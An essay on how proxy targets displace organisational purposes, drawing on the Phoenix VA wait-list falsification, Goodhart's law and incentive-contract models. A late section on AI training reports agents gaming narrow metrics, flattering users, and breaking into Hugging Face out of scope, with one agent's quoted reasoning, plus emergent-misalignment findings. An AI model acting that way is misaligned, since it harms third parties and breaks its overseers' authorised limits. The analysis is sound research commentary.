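# Institutional design to stop proxy targets from overriding an organisation's purpose

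## How a measure comes to replace the purpose behind it

Organisations use numbers to judge whether they are fulfilling their purpose. A hospital tracks waiting times, a school tracks test scores, and a bank tracks new accounts. Once managers tie pay, promotion or punishment to such a number, people tend to find ways to improve it that don't help patients, pupils or customers, and sometimes harm them. Economists usually call this Goodhart's law. Sociologists had described a similar problem, goal displacement, decades earlier. Safeguards range from how organisations choose the number to outside bodies that can overrule it.

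### The waiting lists at Phoenix

In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments at the Phoenix VA Health Care System, the hospital and clinics that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs in Phoenix, Arizona. The department's inspector general sent doctors, auditors and special agents, who reviewed more than a million emails and interviewed 79 people involved in scheduling. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) therefore explains in unusual detail how the wait-time figures went wrong.

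Managers at Phoenix watched three measures of waiting time. For new patients, the wait ran from the day a scheduler created the appointment to the day of the visit, and the goal was 14 days. For established patients, it ran from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to come in. The third measure was the "third-next available appointment", or how far ahead a doctor's third open slot was. Private clinics also commonly use this measure, because the first two open slots may just be cancellations.

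Access measures also affected pay. The director's self-assessment for the 2013 fiscal year claimed large improvements in access, and her rating earned her a 1.5 percent raise and an $8,495 award. VA later took back both. Part of the primary care doctors' performance pay depended on the wait for their third-next available appointment. One doctor who complained about a score of 0 out of 10 learned that his average wait had not stayed under seven days.

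A scheduler would find an open slot, ask the veteran whether it would do, back out of the scheduling program, and then enter the slot's date as the one the veteran had wanted. The computer then recorded a wait of zero days. Investigators asked 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors about desired dates, and 30 of them worked from the doctor's availability in this way. That year, 66 percent of established patients' primary care appointments showed no wait. If an appointment already showed a wait of over 14 days, some staff rebooked the same slot with a later desired date.

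Recorded waits were even easier to shorten for new patients, because they began only when someone created an appointment or put the veteran on the official electronic waiting list. A request on paper had no recorded wait. Staff printed requests and kept them in desks for days or weeks, and one scheduler let them build up for two or three months. In April 2014 about 1,400 veterans were on the official list. Investigators found more than 3,500 others who wanted appointments and were not on it.

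The director of the Phoenix VA had claimed that half of new patients got a primary care appointment within 14 days. The VA Office of Inspector General sampled records from the month the claim was based on and estimated that 16 percent did. Nonprofit Quarterly's *IG Report Eviscerates VA over Phoenix* quotes the interim findings, in which an earlier sample of 226 new patients had waited an average of 115 days, while the official data showed 24. Both samples left out veterans who were still waiting for an appointment. The chief of primary care wrote "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" to a colleague after a doctor at another VA system asked how Phoenix had cut its new-patient wait from 238 days to 7.

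The harm to patients is harder to establish. Investigators examined the records of 3,409 veterans and found 28 clinically significant delays in care. Six of those 28 patients had died, though the investigators could not conclude that the delays caused their deaths. The harm was clearer in other cases. A man in his late fifties came to the emergency department with a sore toe and a blood glucose of 206, a possible sign of new diabetes. His first primary care visit was three months later, when his blood glucose was 739 and he had to go into hospital. Earlier treatment would probably have prevented that admission.

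An internal VA audit found that there were too few doctors to meet the 14-day target. The false waiting lists hid this shortage from the people who decide on staffing.

### Why organisations need proxies at all

An organisation's *purpose* is what it exists to achieve, which at Phoenix is the health of veterans. A *measure* is a number that people use to judge how well the organisation serves that purpose. It becomes a *proxy target* when someone attaches rewards or penalties to it, or optimises it by searching systematically for whatever raises the number. The wait for the third-next available appointment is a reasonable measure of access, but performance pay at Phoenix turned it into a proxy target.

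Hospitals cannot manage for health without numbers, as the inspector general's own work shows. A team of physicians and auditors spent months reviewing 3,409 sets of records and still could not determine whether late care had caused the deaths. No hospital could plan its weekly staffing that way. Progress towards a purpose can also take a long time to show, since badly managed blood pressure may do its damage years later. Organisations usually have more than one purpose, too. Every appointment given to a new patient is one that an established patient cannot have, and the goal of "veterans' health" does not determine how to divide appointments between them.

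*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a "regulator", meaning whoever is steering a system. The regulator has a true goal G, which assigns a value to every state the system might be in. Because its knowledge is incomplete, the regulator cannot act on G, so it acts on a measure M instead, for instance by accepting only states where M exceeds some threshold. The failures that follow all arise from differences between M and G.

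### Merton, Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

People often quote four authors as if they had all discovered the same law. They were making different claims.

In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the American sociologist Robert Merton described how officials learn to follow a rule because it serves some end, then come to value following it for its own sake, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". He called this the displacement of goals. *Goal displacement* now usually means, more broadly, that people come to pursue a means, a rule or a measure as if it were the purpose. The term does not cover an open decision to change the purpose. Merton's official is sincere, with no bonus to earn and no intent to cheat, but he becomes rigid and keeps applying the rule where it no longer helps.

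The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing in the 1970s about the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He spoke of these as two laws, and his police example shows both kinds of damage. Some departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by not recording complaints, which made the statistic less accurate. They could also undermine justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed.

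Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he offered one comparison from Chicago. Vote counting there had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none, yet people trusted the census more. He explained that jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

Charles Goodhart's version came from central banking and concerned a statistical relationship. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) describes the British monetary authorities' experience of running the new approach they adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". His first-person account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a quantity of money they could steer as an intermediate target. Each chose the one that had moved most steadily with national income.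 By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities the banks had chosen. This led Goodhart to remark at a Sydney conference that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

Goodhart says he meant his law as a humorous aside, based on limited observation. It doesn't require anyone to lie, or even to care about the target, only that people adjust to the new regime. That is also the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Goodhart adds that authorities that have set a target want to be seen hitting it, so they may go easy on those who manipulate the result, a point that later users of his law mostly leave out. Senior managers at Phoenix knew that their staff were using improper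 scheduling practices.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), who was writing about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the line from Goodhart through a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Strathern, who popularised it. In her example of examination results, the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from it about the individual student. Besides criticising the data audit produces, Strathern argued that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits", which is close to Campbell's second law.

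Strathern's wording dropped Goodhart's "tend to" and his statistical setting, and it is too strong as a universal law. Campbell thought that some indicators, such as the American cost-of-living index, were relatively immune to distortion despite heavy use. The mathematics does not support a universal law either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors in a measure follow a normal distribution, and a severe one when extreme errors are common enough. Whether a target will fail depends on how it is connected to the purpose and what breaks that connection.

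### Four ways the connection breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four types. The types often occur together, but they need different cures.

*Regressional* failure is ordinary selection on luck. Suppose a health authority promotes the manager of whichever clinic scored highest in this quarter's patient survey. The score M is true quality G plus random error, so the winner probably has good quality and probably also had a good quarter. If quality and error both follow normal distributions around zero, with variances τ² and σ², a clinic that scores m has an expected true quality of

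m × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If true quality and noise have equal variance, a clinic that scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats this type of failure as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives exactly this discount. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it is unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the authority's expectations but does not change the ranking if every clinic's score is equally noisy, so the same lucky manager is promoted.

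*Extremal* failure comes from pushing a measure outside the range in which anyone checked it. A call centre finds that among agents whose calls last six to twelve minutes, the quicker ones solve more problems. It then keeps only the agents with the very shortest calls, and ends up with the ones who transfer every difficult customer. The finding may have been sound for ordinary calls, but it did not cover two-minute ones. More data from the ordinary range will not help much, and because the change can be abrupt, managers are less likely to foresee it than the gradual shortfall in the regressional case.

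In *causal* failure, the organisation acts on something that accompanies its purpose but does not bring it about. For example, wards with complete paperwork may have healthier patients because well-staffed wards manage both. If head office then orders every ward to complete its paperwork, patients get no healthier and nurses have less time for them, even when staff comply in good faith and fill in every form accurately.

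The same mistake can arise in training AI systems. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict human approval, then use its score to train another system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by their score then produces longer answers that are no better.

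*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant name the most common version after a supposed colonial bounty on cobras that led people to breed them. In this version, the regulator's incentive adds the measure M to the agent's existing goals. The agent then looks for another cause of M that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be fixed, and changes that. At Phoenix the ignored cause was the desired-date field. VA had assumed that patients set it, but schedulers could set it too, and doing so was far less work than finding another doctor.

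A better statistical model of waiting times would not have helped. Adversarial failure also grows with the agent's ability, which is one reason it matters to AI researchers. The 2022 paper on reward models left it out of its results on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the measure, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger models.

### Diverted effort, false records and mistaken belief

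The four types describe how a measure diverges from a purpose. To repair the damage, a manager also has to know what staff are doing, and the usual term, *gaming*, is too loose for this. It means raising a measure in ways that do not serve the purpose, which covers both staff who stay within the rules and staff who falsify data.

When staff divert effort towards meeting a target instead of falsifying results, the data remain accurate. In the 1990s the US Passport Office set a limit on how long anyone should stand in line. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* reports that field offices said they had met it, and that the New York office turned a visitor away at the door because he had no appointment. The queue was as short as the office claimed. In Phoenix, a senior doctor writing about the 14-day standard in 2012 advised a colleague to discharge as many patients as possible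 from the clinic and to screen new referrals "very aggressively". Another doctor seemed to be leaving his early morning slots empty, which kept the wait for his third-next available appointment short.

An auditor who checks such figures will find them correct. The problem is what the organisation counts, or how much depends on it, so any fix has to start there.

False records need a different remedy, an independent check, because the work itself may not change, only the account of it. Phoenix lacked the basic tools for such a check. VA had not switched on certain audit controls in the scheduling software, so investigators could not fully determine whether anyone had maliciously altered the data. A better measure would not have prevented false records while the people under pressure could enter the figures themselves.

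*Surrogation* occurs when people come to believe that a measure is the purpose, even when they gain nothing by it. The term's best-known example comes from Michael Harris and Bill Tayler in the *Harvard Business Review*. A company wants to delight its customers and tracks a survey score, and soon its employees think that the strategy is to maximise survey scores. According to Harris and Tayler, simply having a measure produces some surrogation even when no pay depends on it, which experiments can test. If they are right, scrapping the bonus will not be enough, and an audit will find nothing to correct. They recommend having the people who carry out a strategy help draw it up, loosening the link between measures and pay, and using several measures so that no single one can be mistaken for the whole strategy.

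Government Executive describes the Phoenix falsifications as surrogation, along with the Atlanta test scandal, in which teachers and school administrators faced allegations of cheating to raise pupils' scores. This makes the term too broad to be useful, because anyone who changes a pupil's answers knows that the pupil has not learned anything. Many people at Phoenix also knew the difference between the measure and its purpose. When the director's office celebrated its progress in July 2013, an analyst replied that veterans were waiting weeks on a list before anyone created the appointment from which their wait was measured, and called this "unethical and a disservice to our Veterans".

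However, ten of the 30 schedulers who entered the wrong desired date said they had learned to do it that way. As far as anyone can tell, they produced false records without meaning to deceive. Prosecuting them would be the wrong response, but training might help. About half of the schedulers in the primary care clinics had not completed the mandatory course.

### Where an institution can intervene

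Different people usually make the decisions that lead from a purpose to a falsified spreadsheet. Someone chooses the measure, and someone sets the *incentive strength*, which is how much the reward or penalty changes when the measure changes. VA acted on both after the scandal. The acting Secretary removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts, and the department agreed to add staff and patient satisfaction to the Phoenix managers' goals.

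An organisation can also limit *optimisation pressure*, the effort that people or software put into finding whatever raises the number, or make the measure harder to predict. It can have data recorded by people who are not judged on it. It can also keep a *held-back measure*, which it leaves out of rewards and training so that the measure can still show whether the organisation is serving its purpose. The number of veterans on the waiting list could have been such a measure at the Phoenix hospital. In July 2013 the hospital's own ethics consultation recommended telling all staff that number alongside the success figures. The hospital did not publish the number, saying it was still introducing the list in some clinics.

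The division of work also matters. In early 2013, Phoenix stopped its enrolment and telephone staff from booking appointments. Enrolment staff gave veterans a phone number, the people who answered it printed the request, and about three employees elsewhere were supposed to collect the printouts and add the names to the list. Each group could finish its own task while the veteran was still waiting. One alternative is to give staff *discretion*, the authority to act on their own judgement of the purpose instead of following a target or rule.

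A *guardian body* is a board, trust, regulator or internal unit with the power to stop a target that is harming the organisation's purpose. VA's regional office came close to being one. It reported in January 2012 that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules, found the same again in May 2013, and was still waiting for full compliance in July 2014. Headquarters did less, although a national memorandum had described many of the scheduling tricks in April 2010. Hospital directors were supposed to certify every year that they followed the rules, but in May 2013 headquarters waived the requirement for that year after directors objected that investigators might later prove their certificates wrong.

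## Choosing measures and deciding how much depends on them

After the Phoenix scandal, the VA changed what it measured and how much depended on each measure. Economists study these two choices together because how strong an incentive should be depends on how well the measure matches the organisation's purpose. A poor measure may justify a small bonus, but a large bonus on the same measure can do more harm than no bonus.

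### Baker's model of distortion

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the mismatch between the actions that raise a measure and those that serve the purpose. Risk is how much chance affects the measure, and therefore the employee's pay. Baker expresses distortion through the cosine of an angle. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) squares that cosine to get the share of the ideal result that a measure can achieve.

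Suppose a doctor divides her effort, e = (e₁, e₂), between seeing patients promptly and treating them thoroughly. The vector d gives how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the clinic's purpose, and the vector y gives how much it adds to the measure. The value of her work is d·e = d₁e₁ + d₂e₂. The burden of this effort on her is ½(e₁² + e₂²), so each extra unit of effort on a task is more tiring than the last.

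The clinic cannot pay her for d·e, because nobody can measure patients' health well enough to put it in a contract. It pays her a salary plus an amount b, the incentive strength, for each unit of the measure. If she doesn't mind risk, she chooses the effort that maximises her bonus minus the cost of that effort to her, which is e = b·y. The measure alone sets the direction of her effort, and raising b only increases its size.

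The surplus is the value of her work minus the cost of her effort. Pay drops out, since it only moves money from the clinic to the doctor. Substituting e = b·y gives

surplus = b(d·y) − ½b²(y·y),

which is largest when

b = (d·y) / (y·y).

If the clinic could pay for the purpose itself, she would choose e = d and the surplus would be ½(d·d). With the best b, a measure achieves this fraction of that ideal:

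(d·y)² / ((d·d)(y·y)).

The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between d and y. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

If both tasks matter equally, d = (1, 1). Ideal effort is then (1, 1), which is worth 2, costs 1 and leaves a surplus of 1. If the clinic pays for short waits, which depend only on promptness, then y = (1, 0) and the best b is 1. The doctor puts one unit of effort into promptness and none into thoroughness, and the surplus is ½. The bonus is still worth paying, because in this model a doctor without a bonus does no work.

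The number of patients seen per day is a worse measure. Working faster raises it a lot, and thoroughness lowers it because careful consultations take longer. Let y = (2, −1). The best b is now only 0.2, which produces effort of (0.4, −0.2) and a surplus of 0.1. The −0.2 means she makes an effort to be less thorough, for example by hurrying patients out of the room.

If the clinic keeps b at 1, the setting that suited the waiting-time measure, her effort becomes (2, −1). This effort is worth 1 and costs 2.5, so the surplus is −1.5. Any b above 0.4 is worse than no performance pay. The clinic would not see this in its figures, because the measured result y·e rises from 1 to 5 as b rises from 0.2 to 1.

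Managers don't know d and y, and past data may not reveal them. Scores on a test with no stakes may track pupils' understanding closely, but they may stop doing so once teachers' pay depends on them, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Before attaching money to a measure, a manager should ask how people could most easily raise it and whether that would help anyone.

Customer ratings are a common proxy target. Fay and Kozehgaran (2025), in *Learning from Service Experience Ratings*, find that surveys after a service visit help a business monitor its employees' effort, but that a business that relies on them too heavily can neglect the quality that matters most to customers in the long run. The paper distinguishes the quality of the experience from credence quality, which customers can't easily judge even afterwards. For example, a driver knows whether the mechanic was friendly, but probably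 not whether the brakes needed replacing.

### Luck, and tasks that affect each other

Most people do mind risk, and most measures contain some luck. A flu outbreak lengthens every doctor's queue. If the luck has variance σ² and r stands for the doctor's aversion to risk, the best incentive strength falls to

b = (d·y) / (y·y + rσ²).

The clinic has to compensate her for an unpredictable income, and that cost grows with the square of b. For the waiting-time measure with rσ² = 1, this lowers the best b from 1 to ½ and the surplus from ½ to ¼. Distortion had already halved the ideal surplus, so only a quarter of it remains.

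Evidence on pay does not fit well with the idea that risk is the main reason for weak incentives, which implies that jobs with more uncertain results should have weaker performance pay. Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that researchers had not found convincing evidence of this relationship, and that in a range of occupations greater uncertainty went with stronger incentives. One possible reason is that employers in uncertain settings leave more decisions to their staff, and pay for results because they can't tell staff what to do. Noise is therefore a weak guide to how much should depend on a measure, even if the arithmetic is right.

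The angle between d and y can also mislead, because it assumes that work on one task doesn't affect how hard the other is. Budde gives an example in which only one of two tasks serves the purpose, d = (1, 0), while the measure rewards both equally, y = (1, 1). Based on the angle, this measure would achieve half of the ideal surplus. But if each task makes the other easier, as examining a patient makes it easier to write up the notes, an employee who cared only about the purpose would do some of both anyway, and the measure achieves three-quarters of the ideal. If the employee is risk-averse enough, the employer may even do better with this distorted measure than with a perfectly aligned one that has the same signal-to-noise ratio. To judge a measure, a manager therefore has to know how people do the work as well as how the measure is defined.

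### When a fixed wage works better

Most teachers and nurses would do some work without being offered a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, assume that people willingly work up to some limit. They show that a fixed wage can then be better than any form of performance pay in their model, even if the employer can measure one task well and the employee is indifferent to risk.

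Their example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proof assumes that an hour of either kind of work is equally tiring, so how tired he gets depends only on his total hours. It also assumes that he likes to work up to a certain number of hours, and that within those hours he will divide his time however the owner asks. Finally, it assumes that the job is worth nothing to the owner if he does none of the unmeasured work.

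A worker on a fixed wage works as many hours as he is willing to and divides them between tasks as the owner wants. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, each hour earns more on the measured task. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, so he moves all his hours to that task. The unmeasured work stops, and the job loses its value. The owner does best by paying no bonus, because penalising punctuality would not help either. The worker would then drop the measured work and also work fewer hours overall.

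People rarely switch so completely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a less extreme case. A teacher covers basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. As long as the teacher does some of the untested teaching without a bonus, the best incentive strength for test scores is

b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on the tested and untested skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort becomes more tiring as it increases, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one kind becomes as the other increases.

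If B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1 and there is no noise, the formula simplifies to b = 1 − C₁₂. When the two kinds of teaching don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and b is 1, the same answer as in Baker's model with y = (1, 0). When they compete for the teacher's energy and C₁₂ is ½, the best b is also ½, and it approaches 0 as C₁₂ approaches 1 and the competition becomes complete. When they help each other and C₁₂ is −½, b rises to 1½, because working on basic skills makes it easier for the teacher to teach reasoning.

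Even when a task can be measured accurately, whether it should carry a strong incentive depends on what else the employee should be doing, how well that other work can be measured, and whether the tasks compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence on how firms organise pay. In studies of the electronics industry, the perceived difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff. According to the theory, these employees should earn lower commissions than independent representatives. In fast-food chains, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. The theory's explanation is that a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that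 someone else owns.

This evidence shows what firms chose, not what would have happened had they chosen otherwise, and other explanations fit some of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede, for example, that the home-building contracts they cite may lack completion bonuses because owners keep changing the design. Their school example also fits their model awkwardly. A teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, cheated by giving pupils the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating, whereas the model concerns a teacher who honestly drills the tested skills and neglects the rest.

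A fixed wage also has a drawback, because the employer loses any effort people would make only for a bonus. The loss may be small in a hospital ward full of committed nurses and large in a warehouse where most of the job is easy to count. Employers who can't measure an important task have other options, such as restricting the activities that compete with it or giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

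### Combining and pairing measures

An organisation that wants to keep performance pay can add a measure for what the existing one misses. Suppose the clinic asks a colleague to score a sample of the doctor's records for thoroughness, which gives a second measure of (0, 1). If the clinic pays 1 per unit for this score and 1 per unit for short waits, her effort becomes (1, 1) and the surplus returns to its full value of 1. With the second measure, the clinic can even use the number of patients seen per day. It pays ½ per unit for that and 1½ for thoroughness, which again rewards effort at (1, 1).

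Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, generalises this result. The balanced scorecard, a management system by Robert Kaplan and David Norton, places non-financial measures, such as customer satisfaction, beside financial ones. Budde calls a set of measures balanced if no change in behaviour can affect one of them without also affecting another measure or the purpose itself. If none of the measures duplicates the others, such a set can achieve the full surplus with an employee who is indifferent to risk. Every measure then needs some weight in the pay formula, so leaving one out brings the distortion back.

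The weight given to each measure matters as much as the choice of measures. Kaplan and Norton worried that people paid on a simple weighted sum could earn large bonuses by excelling at a few objectives and failing at others, so they suggested minimum thresholds. Budde replies that with a balanced set of measures and the right weights, such uneven results occur only by chance. But employers often get the weights wrong. Budde cites a field study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer of a large financial services company that put most of the weight on financial measures, even though the scorecard was meant to balance them with non-financial ones.

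Some measures also can't go into a contract. Accounting standards let a court check a profit figure, but no comparable rules govern a customer survey, so an employer could dispute the result and refuse to pay. If the contract then covers only the financial measures, it again distorts employees' incentives. Managers can fill the gap with bonuses based on their own judgement, but only if employees trust them to pay.

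Adding measures does little if people can game them all in the same way. A second measure of (2, 0) would not help the clinic, because it too responds only to promptness. A second measure that nearly duplicates the first can make the doctor's pay very risky. For example, the clinic could pair waits, (1, 0), with a patient survey that mostly reflects waits but picks up a little thoroughness, (1, 0.1). In theory this pair can produce the ideal effort, but the clinic would have to pay 10 per unit of the survey score and *deduct* 9 per unit for short waits. Random variation in the scores would then cause large swings in the doctor's pay. Even with rσ² as low as 0.01 for each measure, that risk would cost about 0.9, nearly the whole ideal surplus.

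Phoenix had several access measures, but those for new and established patients both relied on schedulers' entries, so comparing them could not expose a false entry. A measure added as a safeguard should use different data, preferably from different people.

Managers often pair measures so that the easiest way to abuse one will make the other look worse. For example, they pair speed with error rates, and sales with cancellations. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who used piece rates, which pay workers for each item they make, often monitored quality carefully too. Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw studied a law firm whose partners, according to Columbia Business School, concentrated on billable hours and spent too little time on leadership activities that would build the firm, until it changed their pay to reward those activities as well.

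Sridharan and Bui describe a more unusual arrangement, in which one division of a firm evaluated employees on one measure and rewarded them on another that conflicted with it. The firm did this to stop employees from hiding information or working slowly, and it used an informal, subjective measure of customer satisfaction to offset the harm from the conflict. A case study of a single division can show that such a design is workable, but not that it would work better than a simpler one.

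A pair of measures still leaves out whatever neither one covers. Thoroughness and promptness, for example, don't cover teaching junior doctors. If three independent tasks matter equally and the clinic measures two of them, it gets two-thirds of the ideal surplus in Baker's model. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions the result can be much worse, because the bonuses draw attention away from the third task, which may stop altogether.

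IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* says that a narrow set of metrics makes employees neglect unrewarded tasks, but that each additional metric may make the pay scheme too complicated to understand. It suggests that experienced staff will cope better. Adding metrics also dilutes the incentives. If a clinic spreads the same bonus equally over 20 measures, each one determines 5 percent of it, and an employee may sensibly work on the few that are easiest to improve. Subjective evaluation can cover hard-to-measure work without adding another metric, but it is expensive to manage.

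### Experiments on surrogation

Using several measures may also make people less likely to mistake any one of them for the purpose. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term surrogation for this mistake and ran two experiments on how pay affects it. They started from attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people faced with a hard question unknowingly answer an easier one. For example, a manager asked whether customers are satisfied might instead answer with last month's satisfaction survey score.

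Their experiments compared people acting as managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy with others whose pay depended on several. As they predicted, surrogation was more common with a single measure. Self-interest could explain some of this, since someone with a bonus for a survey score has a reason to raise it whatever they believe. But the tendency persisted after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when they changed it so that favouring the old measure cost participants money.

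The experiments used several measures of the same strategic idea, whereas in Baker's model an extra measure helps when it covers a different task. A company that pays managers on three customer surveys may remind them that no survey is the same thing as satisfaction, yet still give them no reason to do the work that customers can't see. Paying on sales and safety covers more of the company's purpose, but managers may still mistake the safety score for safety.

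The same group later tested other remedies. In 2013 Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people who had helped to select a strategy surrogated less. Taking part in the discussion without a say in the choice did not seem to have the same effect, so consultation alone may achieve little. Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams later found support for Harris and Tayler's point that simply having a measure can cause surrogation, even when it affects people's pay no more than other measures do.

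Even if an organisation keeps a measure out of everyone's pay, people may start to treat it as the purpose if it appears on a dashboard. The evidence comes from experiments on people playing a role, so it shows which way pay pushes beliefs, but not how strong the effect is on a nurse who sees every day whether her patients are getting better.

### Acemoglu's argument about AI training

AI developers also have to choose measures, because reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that this training optimises models for poor measures such as user approval, engagement, benchmark results and the share of simple tasks completed. He blames it for cheating, overconfidence and flattery, and calls the outcome "distorted intelligence". He recommends simpler measures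 that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

Acemoglu's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The independent evaluator METR, whose investigation the essay cites, found that agents knew the attack was out of scope and that ethical hesitation very rarely limited their actions. Anthropic similarly attributed its own breaches partly to "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

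This supports the claim that the agents pursued a task at the expense of what their developers wanted. The agents resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, who knows that the owner cares about more than punctuality. They could state the limit they were crossing, so this does not look like surrogation. The developer wants agents to stay within authorised limits, but a score for completing tasks does not measure this.

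The case for *simpler* measures is weaker. Whether an agent completed a task is about as simple as a measure can be, yet it is among those Acemoglu criticises. Simplicity helps people notice which shortcuts a measure rewards, but it does not bring the measure closer to the purpose. Covering what task completion misses may require another measure, such as a penalty for unauthorised access, which makes the training score more complicated. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) is more sceptical of measurement in general, arguing that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test" and that oversight should work through inquiry instead.

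Baker's model gives more support to *narrower domains*. Suppose an agent has two useful actions and one harmless but useless action, with values d = (1, 1, 0), and the measure mistakenly rewards the useless one most, with weights y = (1, 1, 2). The best incentive then achieves only a third of the ideal surplus. If the developer blocks the useless action, both vectors become (1, 1), and the same measure is perfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that constraints on employees can substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess. An agent without access to outside systems can't raise its score by breaking into them. But confinement doesn't fix bad measures inside the domain, so a legal model whose score depends on persuading its users could still learn to sound more certain than the law justifies.

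Acemoglu also objects to how developers train general models. To improve a model at coding or law, they adjust the weights of the whole model, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Acemoglu suspects that chasing a high score on each task distorts performance elsewhere, though he admits that nobody can know this for sure. Research that Schneier quotes in *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs* shows that such spillovers can happen. Models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code sometimes behaved badly on unrelated prompts, for instance by giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans.

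The same research suggests a remedy other than separate models. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The misbehaviour apparently came from what the examples implied about the request, not from the narrowness of the task. The models learned from examples of bad code rather than by maximising a score, so the experiment does not directly test Acemoglu's theory.

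Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, disputes both the diagnosis and the cure. He argues that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, a combination AI safety researchers have long worried about. Acemoglu calls current models a brittle house of cards that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. But the essay also describes AI capabilities as developing fast, and a distorted measure becomes more dangerous if the system pursuing it keeps getting better.

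Gans objects that confinement would prevent experiments and leave discovery to a few. He argues that people would not have AI in their lives at all if governments or the industry had insisted on confinement from the start. He would rather deal with the distortions after they appear, as societies do with people. That is reasonable for a model that flatters its users, since a developer can notice the flattery and retrain the model. It is less reassuring for an agent that breaks into another company's computers, because retraining will not undo the break-in.

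## Limiting how hard a measure is pursued

An organisation that can't find a better measure can limit how hard people optimise for the one it has. A school that admits the top half of applicants on a test will usually get better pupils than one that admits at random. If the school puts more optimisation pressure on the same test, by searching a whole country for the single highest score, it may find a child who saw the paper beforehand.

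### Errors at the extremes

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. As an authority accepts only higher and higher values of M, the effect on G depends mostly on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Measurement errors that are normally distributed and independent of true quality cause only the regressional discount, meaning that high scores tend to overstate quality. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, a clinic that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be about 2 points above average in true quality. A stricter cut-off still picks better clinics on average, though the score slowly becomes a poorer guide to which of the very top clinics is best.

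Now suppose that true quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the error follows a power law. Large errors are then rare but not negligible, because doubling the size of an error always cuts its probability by about the same factor. A clinic of quality g scores above m only if its error exceeds m − g. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the probability of an error above x falls as x^−2.5. A perfect clinic is then 2.8 times as likely as the worst possible one to score above 3, 1.3 times as likely to score above 11, and only 1.03 times as likely to score above 101.

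If typical errors are small, moderate selection raises the expected quality of the chosen clinics towards 1, but extreme selection brings it back down to ½. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from error, so the authority would do as well choosing clinics at random.

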